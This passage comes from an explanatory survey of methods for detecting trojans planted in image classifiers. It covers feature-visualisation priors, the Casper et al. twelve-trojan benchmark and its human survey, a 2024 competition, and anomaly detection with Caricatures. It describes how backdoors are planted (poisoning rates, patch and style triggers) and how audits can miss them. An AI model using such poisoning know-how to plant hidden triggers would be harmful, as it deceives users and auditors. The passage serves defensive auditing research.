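Suppose a search for the cicada output returns a picture of a fork on a white plate. The network may respond to the fork, and the plate may be there only because forks in photographs often lie on plates. The reverse is also possible, and we can't tell which is true from the picture alone.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) raise this objection to priors in general in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They argue that once a search includes information about what makes images look good, it is hard to separate the network's effect from the effect of that information. They add that a prior may suppress useful features that the network has.

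Fel and colleagues think the problem is worst for learned priors. They left methods with such priors out of their comparison of feature visualisations, because a generator that can only produce natural-looking images will do well on measures of realism. They regard smoothness penalties and random transformations as more faithful, since these do not use a second trained model. A smoothness penalty is also a prior, but people can see from its formula what it discourages, whereas nobody can list everything a generator cannot produce.

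An experiment with VITAL, which matches a picture's activations to those of reference photographs, shows how much such extra information can change the picture's content. Görgün and colleagues normally used 50 photographs of the target class. When they added 20 photographs from other classes, CLIP's success at recognising the target class in the resulting pictures fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. The answers of the network under study barely changed, and it still assigned 99.9% of the pictures to the right class.

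The same researchers found a trade-off in pictures of agaric mushrooms. When they weighted the activations by how much each contributed to the network's answer, the picture concentrated on the cap and the colour of the spores. Without the weighting, it looked more like a whole mushroom, which is easier to recognise but includes parts that contributed little to the network's decision.

There are ways to check where a detail came from. In *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*, Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018) ran each synthesised image back through the network and darkened the areas where the chosen units had responded weakly. They ran the darkened image through again. If the response stays about the same, the areas still visible are probably the ones that matter.

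Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, discuss a different check for methods that use a decoder to turn a network's activations back into an image. A second model with the same decoder architecture reconstructs the original image without using the network under study. Distortions that appear in both images probably come from the decoder. They find the comparison tedious for lay users and hard to apply beyond autoencoders. They also point out that an apparent flaw in a synthesised image may be part of what the network responds to, so cleaning it up could remove evidence of that response.

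These checks work better for details the prior added than for details it removed. An auditor can delete the plate and see whether the response falls, but can't do the same with a smiley that the prior kept out of the picture.

### Is a faithful but unreadable picture any better?

One argument for using a learned prior despite the attribution problem is that people learn nothing from an image they can't interpret. Webb and colleagues note that a learned prior makes it hard to tell whether a detail comes from the network or the prior, but they question whether this is really a concern, since the prior may simply provide more realistic and meaningful features. Their own experience gives this argument some support. They used only hand-made priors to study a network that distinguishes two types of white blood cell with 95% accuracy, and the images became difficult to interpret beyond the sixth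 of its ten convolutional layers. However, they suspect that people might be unable to make out the difference between two such similar classes in any case, so a better prior might not have helped.

In tests with ordinary photographs, Görgün and colleagues found that CLIP recognised the intended class in 6.7% of Fourier visualisations and 12.9% of MACO visualisations of a ResNet-50, compared with 66.6% for VITAL and 69.1% for real photographs. When people described the images in their own words, their descriptions of VITAL's images were also much closer to the true class. Avoiding a learned prior is of little use if hardly anyone can tell what the resulting picture shows.

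However, these tests give higher scores to pictures that look like the expected class. If a visualisation of the cicada output showed a fork and no cicada, CLIP would probably classify it as a fork and the test would count it as a failure, even though it was what an auditor needed. The reply is convincing if the goal is to learn how a network recognises ordinary cicadas, but much weaker if the goal is to find a trojan, because a clear picture of a cicada could lead an auditor to think there is nothing else to find.

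### Weaker priors made by hand

A prior that assumes less about what pictures contain can soften the trade-off. Total variation, for example, penalises a smiley no more than a leaf with the same amount of edge. However, the method misses triggers made of fine patterns, and the images it produces from newer networks are often hard to read.

Direct Ascent Synthesis, which builds an image from layers at many resolutions, shows that a hand-made prior produces readable pictures in at least some cases. Fort and Whitaker argue that many images, both natural pictures and noise-like patterns, match the same CLIP description, and that the prior determines which kind the search finds. Optimising pixels directly gave them noise. Randomly changing the image and using several CLIP models added some structure, but the picture became coherent only when they added the layers.

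They also had to stop the search from writing the requested content as words in the picture, which they did by giving a negative weight to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". The words spoiled the pictures, but they also showed that written words can raise CLIP's score for the thing they name. An auditor would want to know this, and a prior that allowed only photographs without text would have hidden it.

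A prior can also describe triggers instead of photographs. The TrojAI final report by Reese and colleagues includes TopoTrigger, a method from the research institute SRI that favours triggers with few separate pieces. It runs the search several times and rewards candidates that differ in shape and colour from earlier ones, which improves the chance of finding the real trigger when the target class is unknown. A smiley patch fits this prior well because it is compact, no matter how rare smileys are. But the method is meant for patches, so it isn't suited to triggers that spread across the picture or depend on its meaning. It also tends to return many candidates, which someone has to sort through.

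### Changing the generator

A search can also keep the generator but give it more freedom. The robust feature-level method changes activations inside the generator, which allows combinations that no input code would produce. The variant that retrains the generator's weights can widen the range of possible images further. Either kind of change can produce unrealistic images if it is large enough, so the search loses some of the generator's protection against noise. A small change may not reach an unfamiliar trigger.

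Casper, Nadeau and colleagues compared seven versions of their patch search, leaving out the generator or various other terms. For each version, they generated patches until they had 250 that the network did not assign to the target class when shown on their own. They then added these patches to photographs and measured the network's confidence in the target class. This confidence varied widely, and the plain pixel version raised it the least. Some of the other versions showed a trade-off between the strength of a patch and how often it passed as something else.

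The poor result for pixels does not fit the simple formula, in which a prior can only lower the best available response. The formula assumes the search finds the best image, but gradient ascent can get stuck on a poor one. A generator can make strong, coherent patterns easier to reach, so removing it does not necessarily give a stronger trigger. Even so, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues say the quality of the generator ultimately limits their method. They also found that asking for several properties at once made the search slower and less successful.

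### Making the classifier robust instead

Engstrom and colleagues leave the image unconstrained and change how the network learns. In ordinary training, the weights *θ* minimise the average error on the training images. In robust training, they minimise the average of the worst error within a small distance *ε* of each image:

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of error(*x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

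For each training image *x* with label *y*, the procedure looks for the small change *δ* that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the changed image *y*. People hardly notice such small changes, so the training discourages the network from relying on patterns that people cannot see.

The researchers trained ordinary and robust ResNet-50 networks, then optimised images to maximise the activation of individual units in the second-to-last layer, with no penalty or generator. For ordinary networks, the results often looked much like the starting image or contained abstract patterns. For robust networks, a unit produced the same recognisable feature whether the search started from noise or from a photograph. The real photographs that activated the unit most strongly also contained that feature, so it was not an artefact of the search.

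Another experiment altered one image until its activations in that layer matched those of a second image. The altered image usually still looked like the first when the network was ordinary, but came to resemble the second when the network was robust. This also worked for pictures from classes absent from the training data, and even for structured random patterns. The result is encouraging for auditors because it suggests that a robust network can reveal features that no photographic prior would favour.

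In the invented example, robust training might reduce the response to noise from 30 to 5. With *λ* = 0, the trigger would then score higher than the noise, even if its response were 12 rather than 20. Robust training usually makes a network slightly less accurate. A larger problem for the auditor is that making a finished model robust requires retraining it, which produces a different network and may weaken or remove the trojan. A developer can avoid this by training the network robustly from the start and then auditing that same network.

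Robust training can also cause a false alarm. Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), in *DISTIL*, warn that if an attacker plants a trojan in a robust network, a search over pixels may find a pattern that fools a clean network more than the suspect one. Comparing the suspect network with an ordinary reference model could then identify the wrong one as trojaned.

Smoothing takes less computation than retraining the network. The auditor averages the network's outputs over many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and searches for an image that raises the average. The noise disrupts patterns that depend on exact pixel values, so the search no longer favours them. The weights don't change, so the trojan remains, but a trigger finer than the added noise may disappear along with the unwanted patterns. Mirzaei and colleagues say that SmoothInv, a trigger inversion method based on this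 idea, applies only to patches.

### Adding realism after the search

An auditor can also search with a weak prior first and try realistic objects afterwards. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues did this to make a network mistake bees for flies. Their synthesised patches contained brightly coloured circles, which suggested that coloured balls next to a bee might cause the mistake. When they pasted a picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, the network's classification changed from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97% confidence.

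This partly solves the attribution problem. A patch might work because of its coloured circles or because of some pattern that nobody noticed. The traffic light has the circles but not the unnoticed pattern, so its success supports the first explanation. However, the experiment shows only that the approach can work, not how often it does. For most of the attacks, the researchers tried up to ten natural objects, and they displayed the six photographs out of 50 in which the chosen object had the largest effect.

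The approach is not automated, because a person has to find a pattern in the patches and think of an object that matches it. It also depends on the first search returning something a person can describe. If that search produces only noise, there is no pattern to replace with a real object, and if the trigger is an abstract texture, there may be no suitable object.

### Recent tests with diffusion models

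DISTIL, the method of Mirzaei and colleagues, tests a diffusion prior directly on planted trojans. They chose the prior deliberately to narrow the search, because searches over pixels often return adversarial noise that works on clean networks too. The method starts from random noise. At each step, the diffusion model proposes a slightly cleaner image, and the method shifts the proposal in the direction that raises:

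log [ *f*(target class | *x*) / *f*(source class | *x*) ]

Here *f* is the network under test, and the source class is the one whose images the attacker wants it to misclassify. The method also adds a little random noise at every step, so that fragile pixel patterns stop working. It keeps the final image if the network assigns it to the target class with, for example, at least 95% confidence. An ordinary picture of the target class could pass this test, so the method then adds the image to held-out pictures of the source class. It measures how far the network's outputs move towards the target class, and a large shift suggests a trojan.

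Across a benchmark's 11 kinds of trojan and three datasets, DISTIL's accuracy at distinguishing clean networks from trojaned ones ranged from 81% to 95%. It averaged 93% on BadNets, which uses a visible patch, and 84% on WaNet, which warps the whole picture almost imperceptibly. DISTIL did better than K-Arm, an earlier trigger inversion method, on three of six rounds of TrojAI models and worse on the other three.

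The WaNet result is good evidence that a method can detect a trojan without reconstructing its trigger. A warp moves pixels around, so no single image added to other pictures can reproduce it. DISTIL must have found some other pattern that the trojaned networks were unusually sensitive to. Mirzaei and colleagues also show recovered patterns that they consider close to the real triggers, but the accuracy figures measure only whether the method picked out the trojaned networks.

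Other recent tests look at spurious features, which are cues that tend to accompany a class without being part of it. Carnemolla and colleagues asked 100 people to compare pictures from DEXTER and the earlier method DiffExplainer with heatmaps of what the classifier had attended to. People more often said that DEXTER's pictures matched the heatmaps in meaning or context, and that DiffExplainer's matched in shape, texture or colour. DEXTER has to describe its pictures in real words, whereas DiffExplainer can freely adjust the numerical encoding of the text. DEXTER's stricter prior may therefore have made the subject clearer but lost visual detail, which would be a disadvantage if the trigger were a texture.

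*UNBOX* (2026) uses generated pictures and lists of words to study classifiers without access to their weights or training data. It found that the class "baseball player" depended more on general signs of outdoor sport than on anything specific to baseball, which led to confusion with sports such as soccer. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to describe what units respond to. It compares its descriptions with the results of DEXTER and DiffExplainer on six ImageNet classes, three of which depend heavily on spurious features. The comparison used a robust ResNet-50, whose features were probably easier to visualise than those of an ordinary network.

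These spurious features are common in ordinary photographs. Photographs of baseball players usually show outdoor scenery, for example, so a diffusion model trained on photographs can draw it easily. Finding such features is therefore little evidence that the same search would find a smiley patch. A better test would plant triggers that are equally strong but differ in how often they appear in the diffusion model's training data, and compare how often the search recovers each one.

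## Can people name a planted trojan from synthesised images?

Casper and colleagues built the network with the fork trojan to answer this question. They planted twelve trojans in it, used nine feature synthesis methods to make pictures of each trigger, and asked 1,000 people to pick the triggers from lists. People who saw pictures from the best single method chose correctly 47% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. With the right method, almost everyone recognised the fork, but no method reliably helped people recognise a change of visual style.

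### Twelve trojans in one network

The trojans are of three types. The success rate is how often the trigger produces the planted answer in validation photographs.

| Type | Triggers | Share of images poisoned, per trojan | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
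| Natural feature | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

Each patch was 64 pixels square, about 8% of the area of a photograph. The team varied the patches' colours, added noise and blurred their edges so that the network could not just learn to detect a sharp outline. For the style trojans, they used style transfer, which redraws a whole photograph in the colours and textures of another picture. For the natural feature trojans, they changed only the labels.

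Half of the patch and style trojans work on any photograph, and each of the others works only on photographs of one category. The green star, for example, makes the network classify wallets as orangutans. To teach the network this restriction, the team also pasted the star into photographs of other things and kept their correct labels.

A search for images that activate a class output may simply produce images of that class, an objection to such tests that Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP (2023), raised with Stephen Casper. If a few pictures of a grinning face were also labelled "dog", it would be odd for the search to produce the face instead of a dog.

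The objection is weaker for this network than for a subtler trojan, because the triggers, though rare in the whole dataset, were common within their target classes. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, or roughly 1,300 per category. The smiley appeared in one in 3,000 images, or about 430, so about a quarter of the training images labelled "bullfrog" had one. The fork appeared in one in 1,500, or about 850, so about 40% of the images labelled "cicada" had one.

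### How the survey worked

Each method produced 100 pictures per trojan, and Casper and colleagues kept the ten that scored best on the method's own objective, regardless of whether they looked like the trigger. They then ran ten surveys, each with a different group of 100 people. Nine surveys covered one method each, and the tenth showed the pictures from all nine methods together.

For each trojan, people saw the synthesised images and chose from eight options. The options were images for the patch and style trojans, and words for the natural-feature trojans. The wrong options had similar colours or meanings to the right one, which made the questions moderately difficult. The team discarded answers from anyone who failed an extra question with an obvious answer.

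The table groups the results by kind of trigger, and splits the patches into two flat graphic symbols (the smiley and the green star) and two things people often photograph (the clownfish and the strawberry). Each figure is the percentage of people who chose correctly, averaged over the triggers in that group.

| Method | Two symbols | Clownfish, strawberry | Four natural features | Four styles | All twelve |
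|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 8 | 31 | 9 | 27 | 18 |
| Fourier visualisation, inner neurons | 5 | 17 | 7 | 18 | 12 |
| Fourier visualisation, class output | 12 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Pattern-producing network, inner neurons | 25 | 34 | 33 | 10 | 24 |
| Pattern-producing network, class output | 85 | 38 | 45 | 6 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 45 | 52 | 25 | 18 | 30 |
| Robust feature-level, changed activations | 50 | 52 | 80 | 12 | 47 |
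| Robust feature-level, retrained generator | 44 | 40 | 71 | 13 | 42 |
| SNAFUE (natural images) | 19 | 38 | 77 | 10 | 39 |
| All nine together | 63 | 54 | 81 | 8 | 49 |

On AXRP, Casper said the synthesis methods ranged "from very non-useful to useful almost half the time". The 49% that became the benchmark's record came from the nine methods combined, and its lead over the best single method is not statistically significant.

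The averages depend heavily on which trojans the team planted. The method that retrains a generator scored 100% for the sandwich and 0% for the jellybeans. The best single method's results also vary so much between trojans that its 47% average has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, if the twelve trojans are a sample of those an auditor might meet. The survey therefore clearly shows that the best single method beats Fourier visualisation, but not that it beats its own variants.

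### Did stronger priors help?

The results roughly fit the idea that a generative prior helps with ordinary things and hides unusual ones. On the four natural features, which included forks and donuts, the two generator-based methods scored 80% and 71%, while the pattern-producing network, which has no prior learned from photographs, scored 45%. On the two symbols, a smiley and a star, the generator-based methods scored 50% and 44%, and the pattern-producing network scored 85%.

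All four patch trojans work more than 90% of the time, so differences in how strongly the trojaned network learned the triggers don't explain why the pattern-producing network lost its advantage on the clownfish and the strawberry. ImageNet has categories for strawberries and for anemone fish, which include clownfish, so a generator trained on such photographs should be able to draw both.

Still, this compares only two symbols with two objects, and the scores within each pair are far apart. The pattern-producing network scored 75% for the clownfish and 1% for the strawberry. It is also biased towards areas of smooth colour, which suits a smiley or a star. That fit, rather than its weak prior, may explain its success with the symbols. Fourier visualisation also has a weak prior, but people who saw its pictures did no better than chance on either symbol.

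The generators also had some success with the symbols. Using images from the method that changes a generator's activations, people identified the smiley 62% of the time and the star 37% of the time. They had eight options to choose from, so even a rough picture could be enough if it looked more like a smiley than like the alternatives. People asked to describe the same pictures in their own words might have done much worse.

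SNAFUE, which pastes natural images into photographs, scored 77% on the natural features but 19% on the symbols, because it can only return images from its collection. Even when the team added the four patches themselves to the candidates, SNAFUE returned the real patch in its top ten for only two of the four.

The benchmark favours strong priors because most of its triggers are recognisable objects. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which introduced a later competition on the same network, expected heavily regularised methods to do well for the same reason. It described TABOR's prior as weak and that of the robust feature-level method as strong. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that a strong prior helps people name familiar objects, but it provides little evidence about triggers that a generator cannot draw.

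A trigger could work reliably and still be hard to name. The style trojans had the lowest scores, although they are about as reliable as the patches and the elephant skin style works 100% of the time. The natural features are the least reliable triggers, but they had the highest scores with the best methods.

### Why the style trojans defeated every method

Four of the nine methods produce a patch, whereas a style trigger covers the whole image. A patch might still contain a sample of the style's texture, but the searches evidently raised the model's confidence in the target class in other ways. Casper and colleagues adapted TABOR to change the whole image for style trojans, but the resulting images looked essentially like random noise.

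TABOR nevertheless has the highest style score in the table, at 27%, including 45% for the jellybeans. Casper and colleagues doubt that this was a real success. They suspect that people who had to choose picked the option the noise happened to resemble most, and that this was sometimes the right one.

Several combinations of method and trigger scored only 0% or 1%. Random guessing among eight options would produce a result that low about once in 40,000 surveys, so the pictures must have led people to choose a wrong answer. The fork trigger, for example, scored 98% with the method that changes the generator's activations but 1% with the method that retrains the generator, although both use the same kind of prior.

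A better baseline than 12.5% for judging a single score would come from showing people pictures made in the same way from a clean network, with the same eight options. If 40% of people chose "jellybeans" from those pictures too, TABOR's 45% would be very little evidence that its pictures revealed the trojan.

### Would several methods together do better?

For each of the eight patch and natural feature trojans, at least one method let people identify the trigger at least 69% of the time. With the best method for each trojan, people identified the trigger 89% of the time on average, but an auditor would have to know which method to trust. When people saw the results of all nine methods together, they identified these triggers 70% of the time.

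Adding pictures from other methods often distracted people. They identified the smiley trojan 97% of the time from the pattern-producing network's pictures alone, but 70% of the time from all the methods' pictures together. For the donut, the score fell from 86% with the best single method to 45% with all of them. An auditor who doesn't already know the answer has no obvious way to tell which method's pictures to rely on.

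Casper and colleagues conclude from these results that auditors should build a toolbox of methods with different priors. That seems right, but auditors also need a way to choose between conflicting pictures. They could test each guess directly. If one set of pictures suggests a smiley and another suggests a lemon, the auditor can paste each into ordinary photographs and see which one makes the network classify them as bullfrogs. The people in the survey could not do this, so their scores probably understate what an auditor with access to the network could achieve.

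### Inner neurons and automatic naming

Visualising the class output worked better than visualising ten inner neurons that contribute to it. With a pattern-producing network, the average success rates were 37% for the class output and 24% for the inner neurons. For the fork trigger, they were 83% and 39%. Casper and colleagues give two likely reasons. The network probably recognises a trigger through a pattern of activity across many neurons, so no single neuron has to represent "fork". Also, most neurons that raise the cicada output have nothing to do with the trojan, so their images are distracting. Some of the inner-neuron runs failed and produced plain grey images, which makes the comparison a little unfair to the idea of visualising inner neurons.

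This is modest evidence against one way of choosing neurons, not against looking inside a network in general. The method picked the neurons that most raised the network's output for the target class when their activations were doubled on clean validation images. A neuron that responded only to smileys would hardly be active on those images, so doubling its activation would have little effect and the method would miss it.

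The team also tried replacing the people with CLIP, which would make such tests much cheaper. CLIP compared each picture with the eight options and gave each option a probability. Its average confidence in the right answer ranged from 6% to 21%, depending on the method. A low score from CLIP is weak evidence that a picture is useless to a person. CLIP dates from 2021, and a newer model that can describe pictures in detail might well do better.

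### Methods that start with the trigger in view

The 16 saliency (or attribution) methods in the same paper had a much easier task in one respect, because their input photographs already contained the trigger patch. The team ran them on 100 photographs and measured how closely each method's map matched the patch's true outline, both in the ResNet-50 and in a second network with the same patch trojans.

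The baseline edge detector marks outlines without using the network, so a method that does no better arguably reveals nothing about the trojan. Of the 16 methods, only occlusion consistently did better. It covers one part of the picture at a time and records how much the network's output changes. Five others did slightly better on average, including LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered versions of the picture.

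The measure is strict, because a map that marked only the smiley's eyes and mouth would match the outline of the patch poorly, even if the network relied on them and a person could recognise the smiley from them at once. The attribution scores also cannot be compared directly with the survey scores, because the two measure different things.

To reveal a trojan, attribution methods need images that already set it off, and Casper argues on AXRP that anyone who has such images could simply look at them. Attribution may have other uses, such as showing in court whether a hiring system relied on an applicant's race. Feature synthesis needs much less information to search for an unknown trojan, and it still helped people name some of the triggers.

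### The 2024 competition

From September 2023 to March 2024, the organisers ran a competition to beat the 49% record, with a prize of $4,000. Entrants sent ten pictures for each of the twelve trojans, or other material such as text, and the organisers surveyed 100 people as before. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, from the computer science laboratory that hosted the benchmark, lists four successful entries in this order:

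1. RFLA-Gen2, by Yun and colleagues
2. FEUD, by Moore and colleagues
3. TextCAVs, by Nicolson
4. Prototype Generation, by Tagade and Rumbelow

RFLA-Gen2 set a new record. It fine-tunes a generator to produce robust feature-level patches, as did one of the benchmark's own methods, which averaged 42%. RFLA-Gen2's win fits the organisers' prediction about strong priors, but they still judged it difficult to help people identify trojans reliably.

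FEUD (Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion), which Moore and Shriver describe alongside their code, works in three stages. It first searches for an adversarial patch, penalising patches that resemble the target class. The user supplies five typical pictures of that class. A captioning program then describes the rough patch in words. Finally, a diffusion model uses the patch and the caption to generate a clearer picture.

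The captions show that the search alone came close to most of these eight triggers. The caption for the smiley was "there is a yellow object with a face on it", and those for the clownfish, the green star, the fork and the donut named the trigger. The sandwich was captioned as a hamburger and the strawberry as a piece of fruit with a bite taken out of it. The only clear miss was the apple, which was captioned as a blue and green object in someone's hands.

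All four captions for the style trojans were wrong. For the jaguar style, the program described a dog standing in the grass with a toy. That trojan's target class is the vizsla, a breed of dog, so the search seems to have produced an image of the target class despite the penalty, which is the failure Filan described.

The fork's caption also mentions a plate, which could come from the network or from the captioning program. Giving the caption to the diffusion model makes the plate more prominent in the final picture, whether or not the network responds to plates.

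In *Meet the Trojan-Hunting SEI Researchers Improving Computer Vision*, an interview published by Carnegie Mellon University, Moore says FEUD's pictures won recognition in the competition as the most realistic and easiest to interpret. However, they came second at helping people name the trigger. A clear picture doesn't help if it shows the wrong thing, and refining a picture can hide how uncertain the original patch was. Shriver says in the same interview that the method mainly looks for patches and is still very experimental.

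Prototype Generation is a form of feature visualisation with a weak prior. It builds a prototype, an image that the network treats as a strong example of a class. Tagade and Rumbelow report that natural features of the class still obscured the trojans, so weakening the prior was not enough to reveal them.

### Scoring words instead of drawing pictures

TextCAVs avoids drawing altogether, so it is not a feature synthesis method. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, describe how it scores words by how much they would raise a class output. CLIP turns a word or phrase *c* into a list of numbers. A simple linear map *h*, trained on ordinary images, converts that list into the activations one might expect in the second-to-last layer of the network under study. The score for class *k* is:

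*S(c, k)* = *w*<sub>k</sub> · *h*(CLIP(*c*))

Here *w*<sub>k</sub> holds the weights that connect the layer to the class output, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose the layer had three units with weights of 2, −1 and 0 for "bullfrog", and the word "smiley" was converted to the values 3, 1 and 5. The score would be 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 5. Calculating this score doesn't require a photograph, because only a linear step separates this layer from the class output.

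The researchers train *h* together with a second map that goes in the opposite direction. They require image activations to survive the conversion in both directions. Text must also come back unchanged after a round trip, because the maps learn from images but later have to convert words.

The result is a ranked list of words, which suits an auditor who has to name a trigger. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the top ten words for "bullfrog" are all frogs, toads and turtles, so the auditor has to ignore expected words like these and look for strange ones. The method can only rank words that somebody thought to test, and it would work poorly on a trigger that has no name. But testing another word takes almost no time, so an auditor can check a hunch immediately.

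With a clean reference model, an auditor could spot the strange words more easily by looking for those that score much higher on the suspect network. The published TextCAVs method does not require a reference model, and neither does FEUD, which uses the five typical pictures instead. The comparison would be unusually easy on this benchmark because the team made the trojaned network by training a standard ResNet-50 for two more passes over the data, so the two networks are nearly the same. Auditors will often not have a clean model so similar to the suspect one.

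### The secret trojans

The entrants knew the twelve triggers in advance, so they could adjust their methods until the images resembled them. To provide a blind test, Casper and colleagues had planted four additional natural feature trojans and kept their triggers secret. Entrants could use any method to identify these triggers, but had only one guess per trojan.

According to MIT CSAIL, the entrants using RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs identified all four trojans. Those using FEUD and Prototype Generation each guessed three correctly, and Nguyen guessed one with SNAFUE. Moore and Shriver guessed a spoon, a basket, a chair and a plant.

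In some ways this is stronger evidence than the survey, because the teams had to name the trigger without a list of options and did not know the answers. Prototype Generation came last in the main competition but led to three correct answers here. Its pictures may have been hard for the public to interpret but still informative to the people who made them.

The task was also easier because the teams knew that four trojans existed and that each was triggered by an object in ordinary photographs, which ruled out styles and abstract patterns. They had already studied four similar trojans in the same network, and they could test their ideas on that network before guessing. The published list includes only entries with at least one correct guess, so it does not give a failure rate. These results suggest that specialists can name an everyday object that triggers a trojan when they know roughly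 what they are looking for.

### A later test on chest X-rays

Nicolson and colleagues then used TextCAVs on a medical network with a planted bias. They took a chest X-ray dataset and removed every patient who had atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung) but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so every remaining patient with atelectasis also had a device. They trained one classifier on the remaining data and another on the full data for comparison.

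They then ranked 5,000 sentences from doctors' reports by their score for atelectasis. Of the top 50 sentences for the biased network, 44 mentioned support devices, compared with 13 of the top 50 for the standard network. The share that related to atelectasis itself was 4% for the biased network and 56% for the standard network.

The comparison network showed that a network trained normally produces thirteen sentences about devices in the top 50, a number that might otherwise have looked suspicious. The bias also resembles an ordinary fault more than a smiley patch does, because hospitals do put tubes in patients with collapsed lungs. But the pool of sentences came from reports that were certain to mention support devices, so it already contained the answer. An auditor whose pool lacked such sentences could miss the bias.

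### What a fairer test would change

Casper and colleagues caution that planted associations are unusually strong, that their benchmark has only twelve trojans of three types, and that multiple-choice questions can make a method look better than it is. They do not regard failure on the benchmark as strong evidence that a method is worthless.

A test of strong against weak priors would need more trojans. If results varied as much as the best single method's, reducing the standard error of an average from 11 percentage points to five would take more than 50 trojans. The triggers should include several each of everyday objects, graphic symbols, abstract textures and things with no common name. The natural features differ from the patches in how the team planted them, how well they work and whether the answers were words or pictures, so any of these could explain a difference in scores.

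The designers could adjust the share of poisoned images until all the triggers worked equally often, then repeat the test with weaker trojans. Reducing that share would also make the trigger less prominent within its target class, so the synthesised images should be more likely to show ordinary frogs and cicadas instead. The designers should keep every trigger secret until the entrants have finalised their methods.

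People in the survey also knew that every set of pictures came from a trojan. A fairer test would include pictures for classes without a trojan and offer "no trojan" as an answer. Reporting a fork in the pictures for a normal class would then count as a false alarm, and the designers could check whether the methods that make forks easiest to recognise also cause false alarms.

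## Do these methods reveal faults that nobody planted or pointed out?

In the survey of planted trojans, every search began with a known target class. An auditor of an unfamiliar network usually knows neither the target class nor what kind of fault to look for. The network may have a trojan, rely on an accidental pattern in its training data, or have nothing wrong with it.

### Telling an abnormal network from a normal one

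In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether pictures of a network's internal processing at least show that something is wrong. They gathered 24 abnormal ResNet-50 networks of seven kinds and 12 reference models that differed from one another only in their random training seed.

The one feature synthesis method they tested is called Caricatures. It runs a photograph *x* through the network up to a chosen layer and records the layer's activations, *f(x)*. It then searches for an image *x′* that produces similar activations, only stronger:

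caricature = argmax over *x′* of ⟨*f(x′)*, *f(x)*⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching activations and adding the results. The image exaggerates whatever the layer detected in the photograph. In practice, the search also uses the same weak priors as ordinary feature visualisation.

Let *z* be the suspect network's caricature of a photograph, and let *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z*<sub>n</sub> be the caricatures from the *n* reference models. The anomaly score is:

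*A* = [average of *d(z, z*<sub>i</sub>*)* over the *n* reference models] / [average of *d(z*<sub>i</sub>*, z*<sub>j</sub>*)* over all pairs of reference models]

Here *d* is LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look that agrees fairly well with human judgement. If the reference caricatures differ from one another by 0.40 on average, and the suspect's caricature differs from them by 0.52, the score is 1.3. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the scores over 50 ordinary photographs and seven layers. They counted a network as detected if its average was higher than that of every reference model.

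The table also includes Integrated Gradients, one of the four saliency methods they tested, because its results were so different.

| Kind of network | Number | Caricatures detected | Integrated Gradients detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on images with added noise | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trained to resist adversarial examples | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Trained on restyled images, to rely on shape over texture | 1 | 1 | 1 |
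| Trojan triggered by altered pixels | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Spurious cue: class number printed in the corner of some or all training images | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| One class missing from the training data | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on images with blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Most networks in the first three rows are noticeably less accurate on ordinary test images, so an auditor would hardly need visualisations to see that they are unusual. The other networks are harder to detect because nearly all of them behave normally except on particular inputs. The one spurious-cue network that Caricatures detected is presumably the one trained with a class number on every image, since it was also less accurate on ordinary images.

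Denain and Steinhardt suggest that removing a class changes a network's features very little because classes share most of their features. A network trained without Welsh springer spaniels can still learn about fur and ears from the other dogs in ImageNet. But it misclassifies every Welsh springer spaniel, so checking its accuracy class by class would reveal the problem immediately. In this case, a plain test set works better than any of the five visualisation methods.

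The result for trojans is more encouraging, though the test was easy by design. Half of the trojaned networks were trained on data that was 30% to 50% poisoned, compared with about 1 in 1,500 images for the fork trojan. The reference models were also unusually similar, which makes small differences easier to notice. When the researchers measured image differences with another version of LPIPS, Caricatures missed one of the six trojans.

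### Detecting a trojan without finding the triggered images

Besides testing whether methods could detect that a network is abnormal, Denain and Steinhardt tested localisation, which means picking out the inputs on which the network behaves abnormally. For each trojaned network, they calculated anomaly scores for 40 ordinary photographs and 40 with the trigger added. They then measured how likely a random triggered image was to score higher than a random ordinary one. Random guessing would give 50%, and with so few images, anything from 40% to 60% could be chance.

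Across seven layers and six trojans, Caricatures produced 42 results, 26 of them within the range of chance. The last layer tested did much better, scoring 69% to 93%. The saliency methods all scored at least 94% on trojans, perhaps because they highlight particular regions of an image and the trigger is in one of them.

Caricatures could detect every trojaned network but mostly couldn't pick out the triggered images. This is probably because the detection test used ordinary photographs without triggers, so the trojaned networks must have processed even clean images unusually. That would have raised the anomaly score for every image and made triggered images stand out less. A small trigger also changes only a small part of what an early layer responds to, and has more influence near the output, where the network combines the evidence for each class.

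A more basic limitation of localisation with Caricatures is that it needs a photograph to start from, so an auditor can only use it to pick out triggered images they already have. It also needs reference models, and a new kind of network would differ from older ones in many harmless ways.

### Pasting one photograph into another

A more direct way to look for faults is to search for things that confuse an ordinarily trained classifier. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues did this with their robust feature-level patches. They found copy-and-paste attacks, in which pasting one natural image into another causes an unexpected mistake. For example, adding a traffic light to a picture of a bee made the network mistake the bee for a fly. They also found that adding a blue object to a picture of an Indian elephant could make the network call it an African elephant. They tried to make traffic lights look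 like flies to the network, but failed.

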